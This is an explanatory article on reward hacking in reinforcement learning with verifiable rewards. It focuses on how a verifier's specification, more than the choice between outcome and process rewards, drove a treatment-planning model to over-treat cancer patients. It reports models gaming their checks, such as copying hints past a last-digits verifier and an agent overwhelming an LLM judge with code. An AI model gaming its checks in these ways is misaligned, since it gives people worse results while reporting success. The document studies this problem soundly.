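# How the verifier's specification shapes reward hacking under outcome and process rewards

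## Outcome rewards, process rewards and the verifier

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes an answer, a verifier (a program or a second model) scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers have used RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, where a verifier can compare an answer with the known solution or run code against tests. They are now trying it in fields such as medicine, where an automatic check covers only part of what makes an answer good. When a check leaves out something important, training can raise the score while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

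The designer of such a reward has to decide whether to give it for the final result alone or for each step, and what the verifier should check. Two influential papers from 2022 and 2023 tied safety to the choice between rewarding results and rewarding steps. Haile Teshome's *RadOncReason* (2025), an experiment in cancer treatment planning, points instead to what the verifier checks. A lenient verifier led a model to over-treat patients, but one that accounted for each patient's risk did not.

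### A model that plans treatment

In a simplified version of Teshome's task, the prompt gives the model a prostate cancer patient's level of a blood marker (PSA), the grade of the tumour under the microscope (the Gleason score) and the stage of the disease. These facts place the patient in a risk group, and guidelines from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network list suitable treatments for each group. The model writes out some reasoning and then fills in a plan that specifies the type of treatment, the radiation dose, the number of sessions and whether to add hormone therapy.

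The policy is the model being trained. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so for any one patient the policy spreads its probability over a vast number of possible plans. A rollout is one complete response that the training program samples from the policy. The verifier reads the rollout and returns a number, the reward.

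Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the goal of all such training as

J(θ) = E[R(τ)],

the average reward R over rollouts τ from a policy with parameters θ. Only two things enter this formula: how probable the policy makes each rollout, and how much reward the rollout earns. If the verifier's rules never mention hormone therapy, a plan with needless hormone therapy earns exactly as much as the same plan without it.

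### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Most of the experiments discussed below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Earlier methods trained an additional network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with others for the same prompt. Developers usually start from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. Each round of GRPO then has four steps:

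1. Sample G rollouts for one prompt. Shao and colleagues used 64, Teshome 8.
2. Score them with the verifier, which gives rewards r_1 to r_G.
3. Compute an advantage for each rollout: A_i = (r_i − mean r) / std r, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.
4. Change the parameters so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to the advantage.

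In the last step, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far in one update, and a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards a reference model, usually the SFT model.

This example uses a low-risk patient and a group of four plans. Teshome's risk-aware verifier gives each part of a plan full credit if it suits the patient's risk group, 0.3 if it would be valid for a different one, and zero otherwise. For simplicity, the example applies that scale to whole plans. Plans B and C below are the high-risk regimen of 80 gray of radiation over 40 sessions, long-term hormone therapy, and irradiation of the pelvic lymph nodes.

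| Rollout | Plan | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Suits the low-risk group | 1.0 | +1.63 |
| B | High-risk regimen | 0.3 | −0.27 |
| C | High-risk regimen | 0.3 | −0.27 |
| D | Valid for no risk group | 0.0 | −1.09 |

The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.37. GRPO makes plan A more likely, plan D much less likely, and the two over-treatments slightly less likely even though they earned some reward, because it scores each plan only relative to the others in its group. If the other three plans had earned zero reward, plan B's advantage would have been +1.73, which is larger than plan A's advantage here.

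If all four rollouts propose the high-risk regimen, every reward is 0.3 and so is the mean. The numerators and the standard deviation are then all zero, which makes each advantage 0/0. Shen and colleagues explain that implementations either add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group. In both cases the advantages are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The same would happen if all four plans were perfect or all four were worthless. This is called saturation. As a result, if a policy already over-treats in every rollout, the reward does not move it away from over-treatment, even when the verifier marks over-treatment down.

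Even when every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the policy can still move, because the KL term keeps pulling it towards the reference model. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, point out that this can even undo some learning. They also show that if each rollout independently passes a pass-or-fail check with probability p, all G rollouts agree with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, that is under 1% when p is one half and about 66% when p is 0.95. Agreement is more damaging on hard prompts, where every rollout fails, because the policy still has something to learn from them. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, no rollout earned any reward on 45.6% of prompts at the start, and one pass through the data reduced that share only to 39.9%.

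Teshome found that, on data covering ten cancer sites, a pass-or-fail check gave every answer within a group the same reward at every training step, and GRPO left the model as it was after SFT. A common remedy is to discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

### Rewarding the result or the steps

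An outcome reward is a single reward for the final result, so GRPO gives every token in the rollout the same advantage. If the reasoning behind plan B correctly describes the patient as low-risk but ends in the wrong dose, the update makes both the correct description and the wrong dose less likely.

A process reward is a reward for individual steps of reasoning or action. In Shao and colleagues' version, a model scores the end of each step, the algorithm normalises these scores across the whole group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. An error can therefore lower the advantage of tokens in its own step and earlier steps, but not in later ones. In their tests on mathematics, this version did better than the outcome version.

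Some process reward methods don't reward each step separately, though. Teshome averaged the step scores, multiplied the average by a weight and added it to the reward for the final plan. GRPO then received one number per rollout, as it would from an outcome reward. How the step scores are combined can cause problems separate from any errors in the scores.

Process rewards also need a verifier to score the steps, and what a high score means depends a good deal on the verifier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts verifiers into symbolic ones, such as answer checkers and unit tests; learned ones; and hybrids that run tests and then use a learned judge to assess style or safety. For steps, it helps to split the symbolic group further, because a program can check a step exactly or check only for something that tends to accompany good steps.

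Hand-written step rules are often loose. Teshome's rule measured how densely the reasoning used keywords from the guidelines, so a step could score well by using the right vocabulary. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) used a tighter rule for school arithmetic, in which the reward was the share of the model's steps whose result matched a calculation in the reference solution. Even under this rule, a correct step could earn nothing if it took a different route from the reference solution.

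A process reward model (PRM) is a learned model that scores individual steps. It can score reasoning that nobody knows how to write a rule for, but its scores are predictions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a PRM brings back, for individual steps, the "gameability and opacity" that verifiable rewards had removed for final answers. The paper replaces the PRM with a check derived from each program operation's declared input and output types, so that a step is "checked rather than predicted".

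Exact step checks of this kind are possible only in some domains. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) has one for access-control policies, the rules for who may open what. It works only for rule sets in which the first matching rule decides, or in which any matching "forbid" overrides every "permit", and the inputs must come from fixed categories. In the treatment example, a program could check exactly whether the model had put the patient in the right risk group, since the guidelines define the groups, but it could not check that exactly whether a paragraph weighing side effects against the chance of a cure was sound.

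### Why process rewards looked safer

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using methods that ranged from rewarding only correct final answers to imitating human solutions and rewarding steps that a PRM approved. Final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% after reinforcement learning on final answers and 22.3% after imitation of full human solutions.

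The models' reasoning differed more. Among problems with a correct final answer, 12.4% of solutions from the final-answer model contained a wrong step, against 3.8% from the model trained with a PRM. These figures are noisy, and the 12.4% could be anything from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to spot the error. The PRM-trained model had also started from SFT on human solutions, while the final-answer model had only a handful of them in its prompt.

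Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only to predict whether the final answer would be right, yet its scores agreed more often with human judgements of the steps (85%) than with the outcome labels it had learned from (77%). Reinforcement learning against that model reduced the share of flawed solutions to 5.5%. Training on outcome labels had, in effect, produced a scorer that checked the process. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

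Their safety argument went beyond these results, and they said nobody had yet tested it. Rewarding an assistant for a user's overall satisfaction also rewards it for steering the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a person instead judges each action on its own, later changes in the user do not affect that action's reward, so training does not select for causing those changes. Process feedback also favours steps that people can understand, because people have to understand the steps to judge them.

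Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made a stronger case for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to MATH problems, trained a PRM on them, and compared it with a reward model trained on final answers. For each test problem, they sampled many solutions and checked the answer of the one each reward model scored highest. The PRM's selections were correct 78.2% of the time, and it beat the outcome-trained model regardless of how many solutions were sampled. A smaller experiment that used identical training data for both models also favoured process supervision. Lightman and colleagues called process supervision "inherently safer" and noted that it also improved performance here. But they never trained a policy against either reward model. Picking the best of a fixed set of solutions tests a reward model much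 less severely than policy training, in which thousands of updates push the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

Later results are mixed. Using a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, Palandye and colleagues reached 63.7% accuracy with step rewards and 53.8% with outcome rewards. But on a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of the step-rewarded solutions were logically well-formed, compared with 40% of the outcome-rewarded ones. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that under standard assumptions about the training data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps.

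### Where the reward goes and what the verifier checks

Shen and colleagues separate a reward's density, meaning how many points in a response receive a signal, from its source, meaning what produces the score. For treatment planning, a slightly finer distinction matters, because two programs of the same type can check quite different things. We therefore separate reward assignment, which is where the reward goes, from the verifier specification, which is what the verifier checks and how much credit it gives for each item.

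To change the assignment alone, a developer can keep the risk-aware rules and apply them to each decision in plan B separately. Suppose radiotherapy suits this patient, but the dose and the hormone therapy are meant for a higher risk group. Under the rules, the three decisions score 1, 0.3 and 0.3. The verifier checks the same things whether the developer awards the average of these scores at the end or awards each score at the step where the model made that decision.

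We can change the specification alone by keeping a single reward at the end of each of the four rollouts but using a lenient verifier that checks only whether the dose falls in a broad range, whatever the patient's risk. Plans A, B and C now score 1 and plan D scores 0, so the advantages are +0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for D. GRPO reinforces the over-treatments exactly as much as the correct plan, although the reward still arrives at the end of each rollout.

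Experiments seldom change only one choice, because rewarding steps usually requires a new scorer with its own specification. Teshome's process runs kept the check on the final plan and added either the keyword count or a learned PRM. This changed both what earned reward and where the reward came from, so either change could explain a gap between those runs and the outcome-only runs.

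## What counts as reward hacking, and the ways a verifier can be wrong

We have to distinguish reward hacking from other kinds of failure before we can find its causes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It compares the proxy reward, which the training verifier gives, with the true reward, which a verifier would give if it correctly checked everything the designers care about.

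### Two rewards that rank policies differently

Write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for the average rewards of a policy π. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. The lenient dose-range verifier for treatment plans gives an example. Take the risk-aware score as the true reward, and consider two policies for low-risk patients:

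| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable plan 60% of the time, worthless plan 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| High-risk regimen every time | 1.0 | 0.3 |

A proxy can leave something out without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth a reward of 1. Suppose the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom. To score higher on this proxy, the robot must clean at least one more of those two rooms, and it can give up at most the kitchen, so the true reward never falls. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but earns less true reward (1 versus 2).

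Even the two-room proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. One that always cleans only the attic has a reward of 1 on both measures, so switching to it raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for finite environments that, over the set of all randomised policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not remove the problem.

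Language models sample their outputs, so almost any imperfect verifier is likely to be hackable in this sense, which makes the label weak. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that their definition may be too strict. It also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward that training would almost never reach. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Hackability is a property of two rewards, whereas reward hacking happens in a training run, when the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls.

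### When training favours accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study when a run takes that path. They assume a fixed pass-or-fail verifier that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. Responses then fall into three groups: correct ones (G), accepted errors or "hacks" (H), and rejected ones (N). If the policy produces the first two with probabilities p_G and p_H, then

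- acceptance is p = p_G + p_H, which is the proxy reward;
- the hacked share is q = p_H / p, the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong;
- correctness is p_G = p(1 − q), which is the true reward.

A small example from Moya and colleagues shows one reason training can favour hacks even though the verifier gives them the same reward as correct responses. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.2 for the correct answer, 0.3 for the hack and 0.5 for the rejected answer. The policy has a separate adjustable score for each answer, and a softmax function turns the scores into these probabilities. Gradient ascent on the probability of acceptance, p, which is 0.5 here, raises each accepted answer's score at a rate equal to that answer's probability times 1 − p. The rate is 0.10 for the correct answer and 0.15 for the hack, which gains more because the policy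 already produces it more often. In this example, the hacked share grows exactly when p_H is greater than p_G.

In a neural network the answers share parameters, so an update that favours one answer also moves the others. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the three groups, meaning the directions in parameter space that raise each group's probability fastest. If training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, the hacked share grows if and only if

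(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. In treatment planning, this could happen if learning to write a complete plan also made the model lean towards stronger treatment. The second term, which they call hack bias, is never negative. With the gradients held fixed, it grows with the hacked share, so hacks that are already common tend to become more common.

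They tested the condition in a simulation where the policy picks from a fixed list of responses. Every run started with two-thirds acceptance and a hacked share of 30%, which made the hack bias 1.2. They varied only the features of the rejected responses, which set the leakage to +1, −1 or −3. At +1, correctness rose briefly and then fell. At −1 it rose for longer before falling, and at −3 it rose throughout. The same verifier and starting mix of responses can therefore lead to reward hacking or not, depending on how the policy generalises from one response to another.

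A growing hacked share is not yet reward hacking, because acceptance may be growing faster. Correctness falls only when

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt,

that is, when the loss from the shift towards hacks exceeds the gain from higher acceptance. In the three-answer example, the loss is 0.006 per unit of training time and the gain is 0.038, so the correct answer becomes more likely even as the hack takes a larger share. That does not last. By the time acceptance reaches 95%, few rejected answers remain to be converted, and the correct answer is losing probability to the hack.

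Moya and colleagues saw the same pattern in the simulation when they varied the initial hacked share. When the share started at 10%, correctness rose throughout the run. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. An evaluation early in the 30% run would have shown both rewards improving.

### A verifier that checks only the last pair

Moya and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a language model. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, and six digits to convert. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, the input 121122 becomes 122112122121. A response is correct only if all twelve digits of the final answer are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a twelve-digit hint with the correct last two digits but at least one error in the first ten, so a model that copies the hint gets full reward for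 a wrong answer.

The policy was Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The researchers first used SFT to teach it to solve the task and to copy the hint. They finished SFT with a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers with a wrong last digit. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, each with two prompts and eight responses per prompt, and repeated this with five random seeds. As an ablation, they ran the same procedure from a second SFT mixture. These are the results on test prompts before and after GRPO:

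| SFT mixture (correct / copied hint / rejected) | Acceptance | Correctness | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 / 40 | 69.5% → 99.4% | 30.5% → 2.2% | 56.2% → 97.8% |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 80.5% → 98.8% | 31.2% → 0.5% | 61.2% → 99.5% |

With the first mixture, all three measures moved in the same direction in every seed. This meets the strict definition of reward hacking, and it took only 320 sampled responses per run.

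The ablation shows that the result does not depend on one particular SFT mixture, but it does not isolate the effect of the initial proportion of hacks, because changing the demonstrations also changes how the responses share parameters. With both mixtures, the model produced more hacks than correct answers before GRPO began (39.1% against 30.5% with the first), so neither run tests whether a rare hack would spread.

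The researchers had also taught the model the hack, put the material for it in every prompt and trained without a KL penalty. The experiment shows that an incomplete check can lead a model to use a known shortcut almost exclusively, but not how readily a model would discover one.

The researchers also did not run plain GRPO with a verifier that checked all twelve digits. The closest comparison used a correction based on correctness labels for audited responses, and correctness rose instead. Every run rewarded only the final answer. Rewarding each replacement separately would also have added checks on the ten missing digits, so it would have changed two things at once, as Teshome's process runs did.

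### Five kinds of verifier error

A verifier can be wrong in ways other than omitting part of the task. The table gives an example from treatment planning of each of five kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Omitted constraint | No rule mentions hormone therapy |
| Constraint checked too loosely | Any dose in a broad range passes, whatever the patient's risk |
| Credit for a stand-in quantity | Reasoning earns reward for its density of guideline keywords |
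| Random noise | The program misreads one plan in ten, regardless of content |
| Outdated rule | The verifier applies a guideline that doctors no longer follow |

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) gives an earlier classification with three categories. In a scope error, the reward measures the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors traffic speed only on highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. The last-pair verifier makes this error. In an ontological error, the reward uses a different quantity to capture the intended concept, which is the stand-in case. In misweighting, the reward counts the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. A verifier that gave over-treatment a score of 0.9 instead of 0.3 would be misweighted. Such a verifier fits best with the loose checks, because both give a violation too much credit.

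*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that how often an error occurs matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

**Omitted constraints** can do little harm if the policy does not learn to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training on programming tasks whose test suites let some wrong programs through. Close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs. But the share of reward going to accepted errors did not grow in any of the three experimental families, and in one it drifted down.

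A verifier can be too loose. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimals, and deliberately corrupted the verifier. One version accepted any answer within a fixed relative error of the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, so the rewards saturated and accuracy levelled off below what the models reached with an exact verifier.

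Egashira and colleagues then halved the tolerance so that it covered errors on only one side of the right answer. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, especially the larger one. They suggest that a one-sided tolerance steadily pushes the policy towards over- or underestimation. A treatment verifier that tolerates too much treatment but not too little is one-sided in the same way, although an experiment on sums cannot show how strong the effect would be in medicine.

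**Stand-in quantities.** Another of Gupta and Joshi's verifiers accepted any response that contained a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly sound working, and accuracy was 64.3%. When it was "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by a made-up output, and accuracy was 0.6%. They report 85.6% accuracy with a clean verifier.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. For each phrase, they computed a conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under the true reward, of responses containing that phrase. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, because training reinforced responses that were worse than average. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, while rare phrases with a negative one faded away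 harmlessly. A stand-in is therefore most dangerous when the policy already produces it often and it tends to appear in bad answers.

**Random noise.** Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whatever their content. The difference between these rates is Youden's index, J = 0.5, and the policy's average proxy reward is

0.3 + 0.5 × true reward.

When J is positive, this formula ranks all policies in the right order, so the proxy is unhackable even by the strict definition of Skalse and colleagues. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that under GRPO, the advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one, on average, by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Noise therefore weakens the signal, but learning reverses only if J is negative.

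Real training runs don't always match the theory. Gupta and Joshi report that one Qwen model scored 72.0% on a set of competition problems when the rewards for 40% of the questions were wrong, close to its 75.9% without noise. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were wrong, even though J is 0.4 at that noise level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

**Outdated rules** need not cause hacking if the verifier still ranks outputs roughly correctly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a verifier that lacked one current rule did no measurable harm. A learned verifier can also go out of date while the rules stay the same, because the policy starts to produce outputs unlike the ones the verifier learned from. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tracks this in image generation. As the policy changed, a frozen judge agreed less and less with an external panel. Over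 five rounds, the researchers updated the judge on new images that it had labelled itself. Each update helped only briefly, and the peak correlation with the panel fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

Applying a verifier's rules more accurately reduces noise but cannot fix a bad specification. Gupta and Joshi point to training in which a strong judge scored answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Judges who did not use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

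### Hard cases

A model may recommend the wrong treatment because it cannot work out the patient's risk group. If the verifier gives those plans low scores, the proxy and true rewards are both low, and the failure is one of ability. A lenient verifier makes this kind of failure harder to distinguish from reward hacking, because it rewards a weak model's mistakes before reinforcement learning has had any effect. In the last-pair experiment, 39.1% of responses were wrong but accepted before training. The experiment showed reward hacking because GRPO then raised acceptance while correctness fell, a change that could not be detected from the final model alone. Lack of ability can also protect against hacking. Gupta and Joshi note that a policy too weak to produce a trigger cannot exploit it.

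A model that stops learning is harder to classify. Under the tolerant arithmetic verifier, the proxy reward approached its maximum while the true reward rose and then stalled. Because the true reward never fell, this was not reward hacking, although the model ended up less accurate than it would have been with an exact verifier. That loss is visible only in comparison with a run that used an accurate verifier. Plateaus and collapse should be distinguished because they respond differently to exact verification. When Egashira and colleagues used an exact verifier on one step in ten, training mostly recovered from the plateaus, but preventing collapse required an exact verifier on every second step.

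Sometimes a model exploits a gap that nobody had thought to close. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to insert increasingly complex code into its answers to search tasks. The code overwhelmed the language model acting as judge, which then accepted wrong results. The researchers stopped this by adding a general check on style. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments that leave constraints implicit, but describes the boundary as fuzzy because the two together specify the task. Behaviour can count as reward hacking whether or not anyone had written a rule against it, because the true reward covers what the designers care about, including things they forgot to check.

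This means that somebody has to decide what the designers care about. When Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that rejected every answer in English, their Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic improved. The model found a harmless way around a faulty check if only the arithmetic matters, but the true reward may well have fallen if the users cannot read Chinese. Over-treatment poses the same problem. A needlessly strong regimen may control the cancer just as well as a suitable one, so it counts as an error only if the true reward includes the harm to the patient.

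## An experiment that varied the verifier and the reward type in cancer treatment planning

Treatment guidelines already account for the harm of over-treatment by recommending milder treatment for lower-risk patients. *RadOncReason* tests what happens when a verifier follows the guidelines' risk groups and when it ignores them. Haile Teshome wrote it alone as a final project for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, with advice from two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Its footer is dated 2025, but Stanford's *cs224r final projects* lists it under spring 2026.

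Teshome set out to test whether process rewards would beat outcome rewards. Once the verifier accounted for risk, they did not, so Teshome shifted the emphasis to the verifier. The main conclusion, "reward design outweighs reward type", therefore comes from a comparison that was not the experiment's original purpose.

### Patients, plans and rewards

Teshome could not get access to UCSF hospital records in time, so the experiment used 500 prostate cancer cases from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data. Fifty of them served as the test set. Teshome sorted the patients by risk and stage and used the US guidelines to derive a reference plan for each, with reasoning to justify it. These plans are hypothetical, since all the men in this TCGA cohort had surgery to remove the prostate, as *Dysregulation of the PRUNE2/PCA3 genetic axis in human prostate cancer* describes.

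The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. It went through the reference reasoning and plans three times in SFT and then had two passes of GRPO. Teshome repeated the main runs with three random seeds. The reward for a rollout τ was

R(τ) = 0.9 Σ_f w_f c_f(τ) + 0.1 R_format,

where f runs over the fields of the plan, such as dose or hormone therapy, w_f is the weight of a field, and R_format covers the layout of the answer. The credit c_f follows the risk-aware scale of 1, 0.3 or 0. Teshome does not list the weights. If they add up to one, a well-formatted plan in which every field belongs to the wrong risk group earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37.

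The lenient verifier checked only the dose, which is weak evidence that a plan fits the patient. *Apparent Diffusion Coefficient as an Early Predictive Factor* describes a hospital that, from 2009 to 2013, gave both intermediate- and high-risk patients 80 gray in 2-gray sessions. The hospital varied the hormone therapy, giving intermediate-risk patients six months and high-risk patients 24. A dose check would not detect a swap of the two groups' hormone courses.

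The difference matters most for low-risk patients, many of whom need no immediate treatment. *The contemporary management of prostate cancer* (Chakrabarti, Albertsen and colleagues, 2025) describes active surveillance as the preferred option for low-risk men expected to live more than ten years. Fewer than 1% of men with the lowest grade of tumour die of it within 10 to 15 years. Raising the radiation dose increases late bowel problems without improving survival, and irradiating the pelvic lymph nodes adds long-term side effects.

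In the process runs, the total reward was

R_process(τ) = R(τ) + λ · (1/T) Σ_t g(z_t).

Here λ is the weight on the step scores, and g scores each of the T steps z_t using either the keyword count or the learned PRM. The PRM was trained on step labels derived from the verifier. The write-up omits the value of λ, so the relative influence of plans and steps is unknown.

### Results

Concordance in the table below is the average verifier score on the test patients. Decision overlap measures agreement with the decisions in the reference reasoning. PPO is an older algorithm that, unlike GRPO, trains a second network to predict the reward.

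| Model | Verifier in training | Concordance | Decision overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 72B model | none | 0.534 | 0.14 |
| Untrained 7B model, reasoning step by step | none | 0.664 | 0.05 |
| SFT only | none | 0.970 | 0.99 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | risk-aware | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| GRPO, outcome and keyword rewards | risk-aware | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| GRPO, outcome reward and learned PRM | risk-aware | 0.778 | 0.99 |
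| PPO, outcome reward | risk-aware | 0.789 | 0.99 |
| Process reward | lenient | 0.789 | 0.20 |

The model gave low- and intermediate-risk patients the high-risk regimen under the lenient verifier but not under the risk-aware one. With the risk-aware verifier, GRPO reached a perfect score with or without the keyword reward.

Teshome also compared the trained models with the SFT model on matched patients. GRPO scored 0.030 higher than the SFT model, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.015 to 0.048. PPO scored 0.166 lower, and the run with the learned PRM scored 0.177 lower. These losses imply an SFT score of 0.955, but the table gives 0.970, so the losses and the table may be based on different SFT runs. The discrepancy is too small to change the ranking.

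The PPO model and the model trained with the learned PRM failed in different ways. The PPO model scored below 0.9 on 48% of patients and prescribed 0.96 gray too much on average. The PRM-trained model scored below 0.9 on every patient and prescribed 1.04 gray too little, which suggests it repeated the same fault in every plan. The SFT model scored below 0.9 on 8% of patients, or four of the 50. Teshome did not include the lenient run in this breakdown, although dose errors would have directly measured over-treatment.

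To find out what had gone wrong with the PRM, Teshome used it to score 2,616 completions from the test sets. It gave nearly all of them about 0.70, whether the plans were good or bad. Its scores had a rank correlation of −0.47 with the true ones, so when its scores did differ, it tended to score worse plans higher. However, this correlation pools different models and patients, while GRPO compares only rollouts for the same patient. Teshome adds that the PRM was a small trial model and that a better-trained one might behave differently.

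Teshome calls the PRM result reward hacking, but the total reward may not have risen. That total still included the risk-aware score, which fell by almost 0.2. A PRM whose output barely changes could offset that drop only if λ was large. Another possible explanation is GRPO's normalisation, which can let a poor step scorer steer the policy even when its scores hardly vary. When the verifier gives every plan for a patient the same score, only the step scores differ, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences. If two otherwise equal plans get 0.02 and 0.04 from their step scores, their advantages are −1 and +1, just as they would be with 0.2 and 0.4.

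### How firm is the over-treatment result?

The evidence for over-treatment comes from the run under the lenient verifier, which is the run reported in the least detail. Teshome gives the run's concordance and decision overlap in the text, but no number of seeds, confidence interval or count of over-treated patients. Teshome also doesn't report the lenient verifier's scores before and after training, which would show whether the proxy reward rose, as it must in reward hacking.

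A model that gives every patient the high-risk regimen could plausibly reach the concordance of 0.789. High-risk patients would score 1, and the others would score 0.37 if every field of their plans belonged to the wrong group. The average would then be 0.789 if about a third of the test patients were at low or intermediate risk. In the TCGA cohort, 61% of the men had tumours that had spread beyond the prostate, which puts them in the high-risk group, and some of the rest had high-grade tumours. If Teshome used the stage found at surgery, at most 39% were at low or intermediate risk.

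The decision overlap of only 0.20 is harder to explain. If two-thirds of the patients still received the right plan, most decisions should have matched the reference. The PPO model had the same concordance to three decimal places, but its overlap was 0.99. Something other than the choice of regimen probably changed in the lenient run, perhaps the way the model wrote its reasoning.

The PPO result also shows that low concordance alone does not mean the verifier is bad. The PPO model trained on outcome rewards from the risk-aware verifier, but its concordance still fell about as much as that of the model trained under the lenient verifier. Teshome found the same PPO score after one and three passes through the data and concluded that the algorithm had converged on a worse policy.

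### The missing run

To separate the effect of the verifier from that of the reward type, an experiment needs all four combinations. Teshome reports three:

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome and process rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **Lenient verifier** | not reported | 0.789 |
| **Risk-aware verifier** | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The right-hand column supports the claim that the verifier matters when there is a process reward. The bottom row supports the claim that adding the keyword reward does no measurable harm when the verifier accounts for risk. Neither comparison shows what an outcome reward would have done under the lenient verifier.

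If that run had also ended near 0.789, the lenient verifier would have been enough to cause the over-treatment. If it had stayed near the SFT model's 0.970, the damage would have required both the lenient verifier and the process reward. In that case, dropping the keyword reward would have prevented most of the damage without changing the verifier.

It could plausibly have stayed near 0.970. After SFT, the model already produced mostly correct plans, so nearly all its doses would have fallen within the broad band. With only an outcome reward, most groups would therefore have been saturated, with their plans tied on reward. The keyword reward would have broken those ties. If explanations of the high-risk regimen, which involves hormones and lymph nodes, contained more of the listed keywords, the process reward could have pushed the model towards over-treatment, which the lenient verifier would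 not have penalised.

An outcome reward can cause reward hacking in medicine when its checks are too loose. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model learned to answer medical questions using rewards from a judge that checked each complete answer against a list of criteria. The model's score on criteria of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Tests before training showed that recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower an answer's score. But that model started with a low score and had much room to improve, whereas Teshome's model had probably almost reached the maximum under the lenient verifier before GRPO began.

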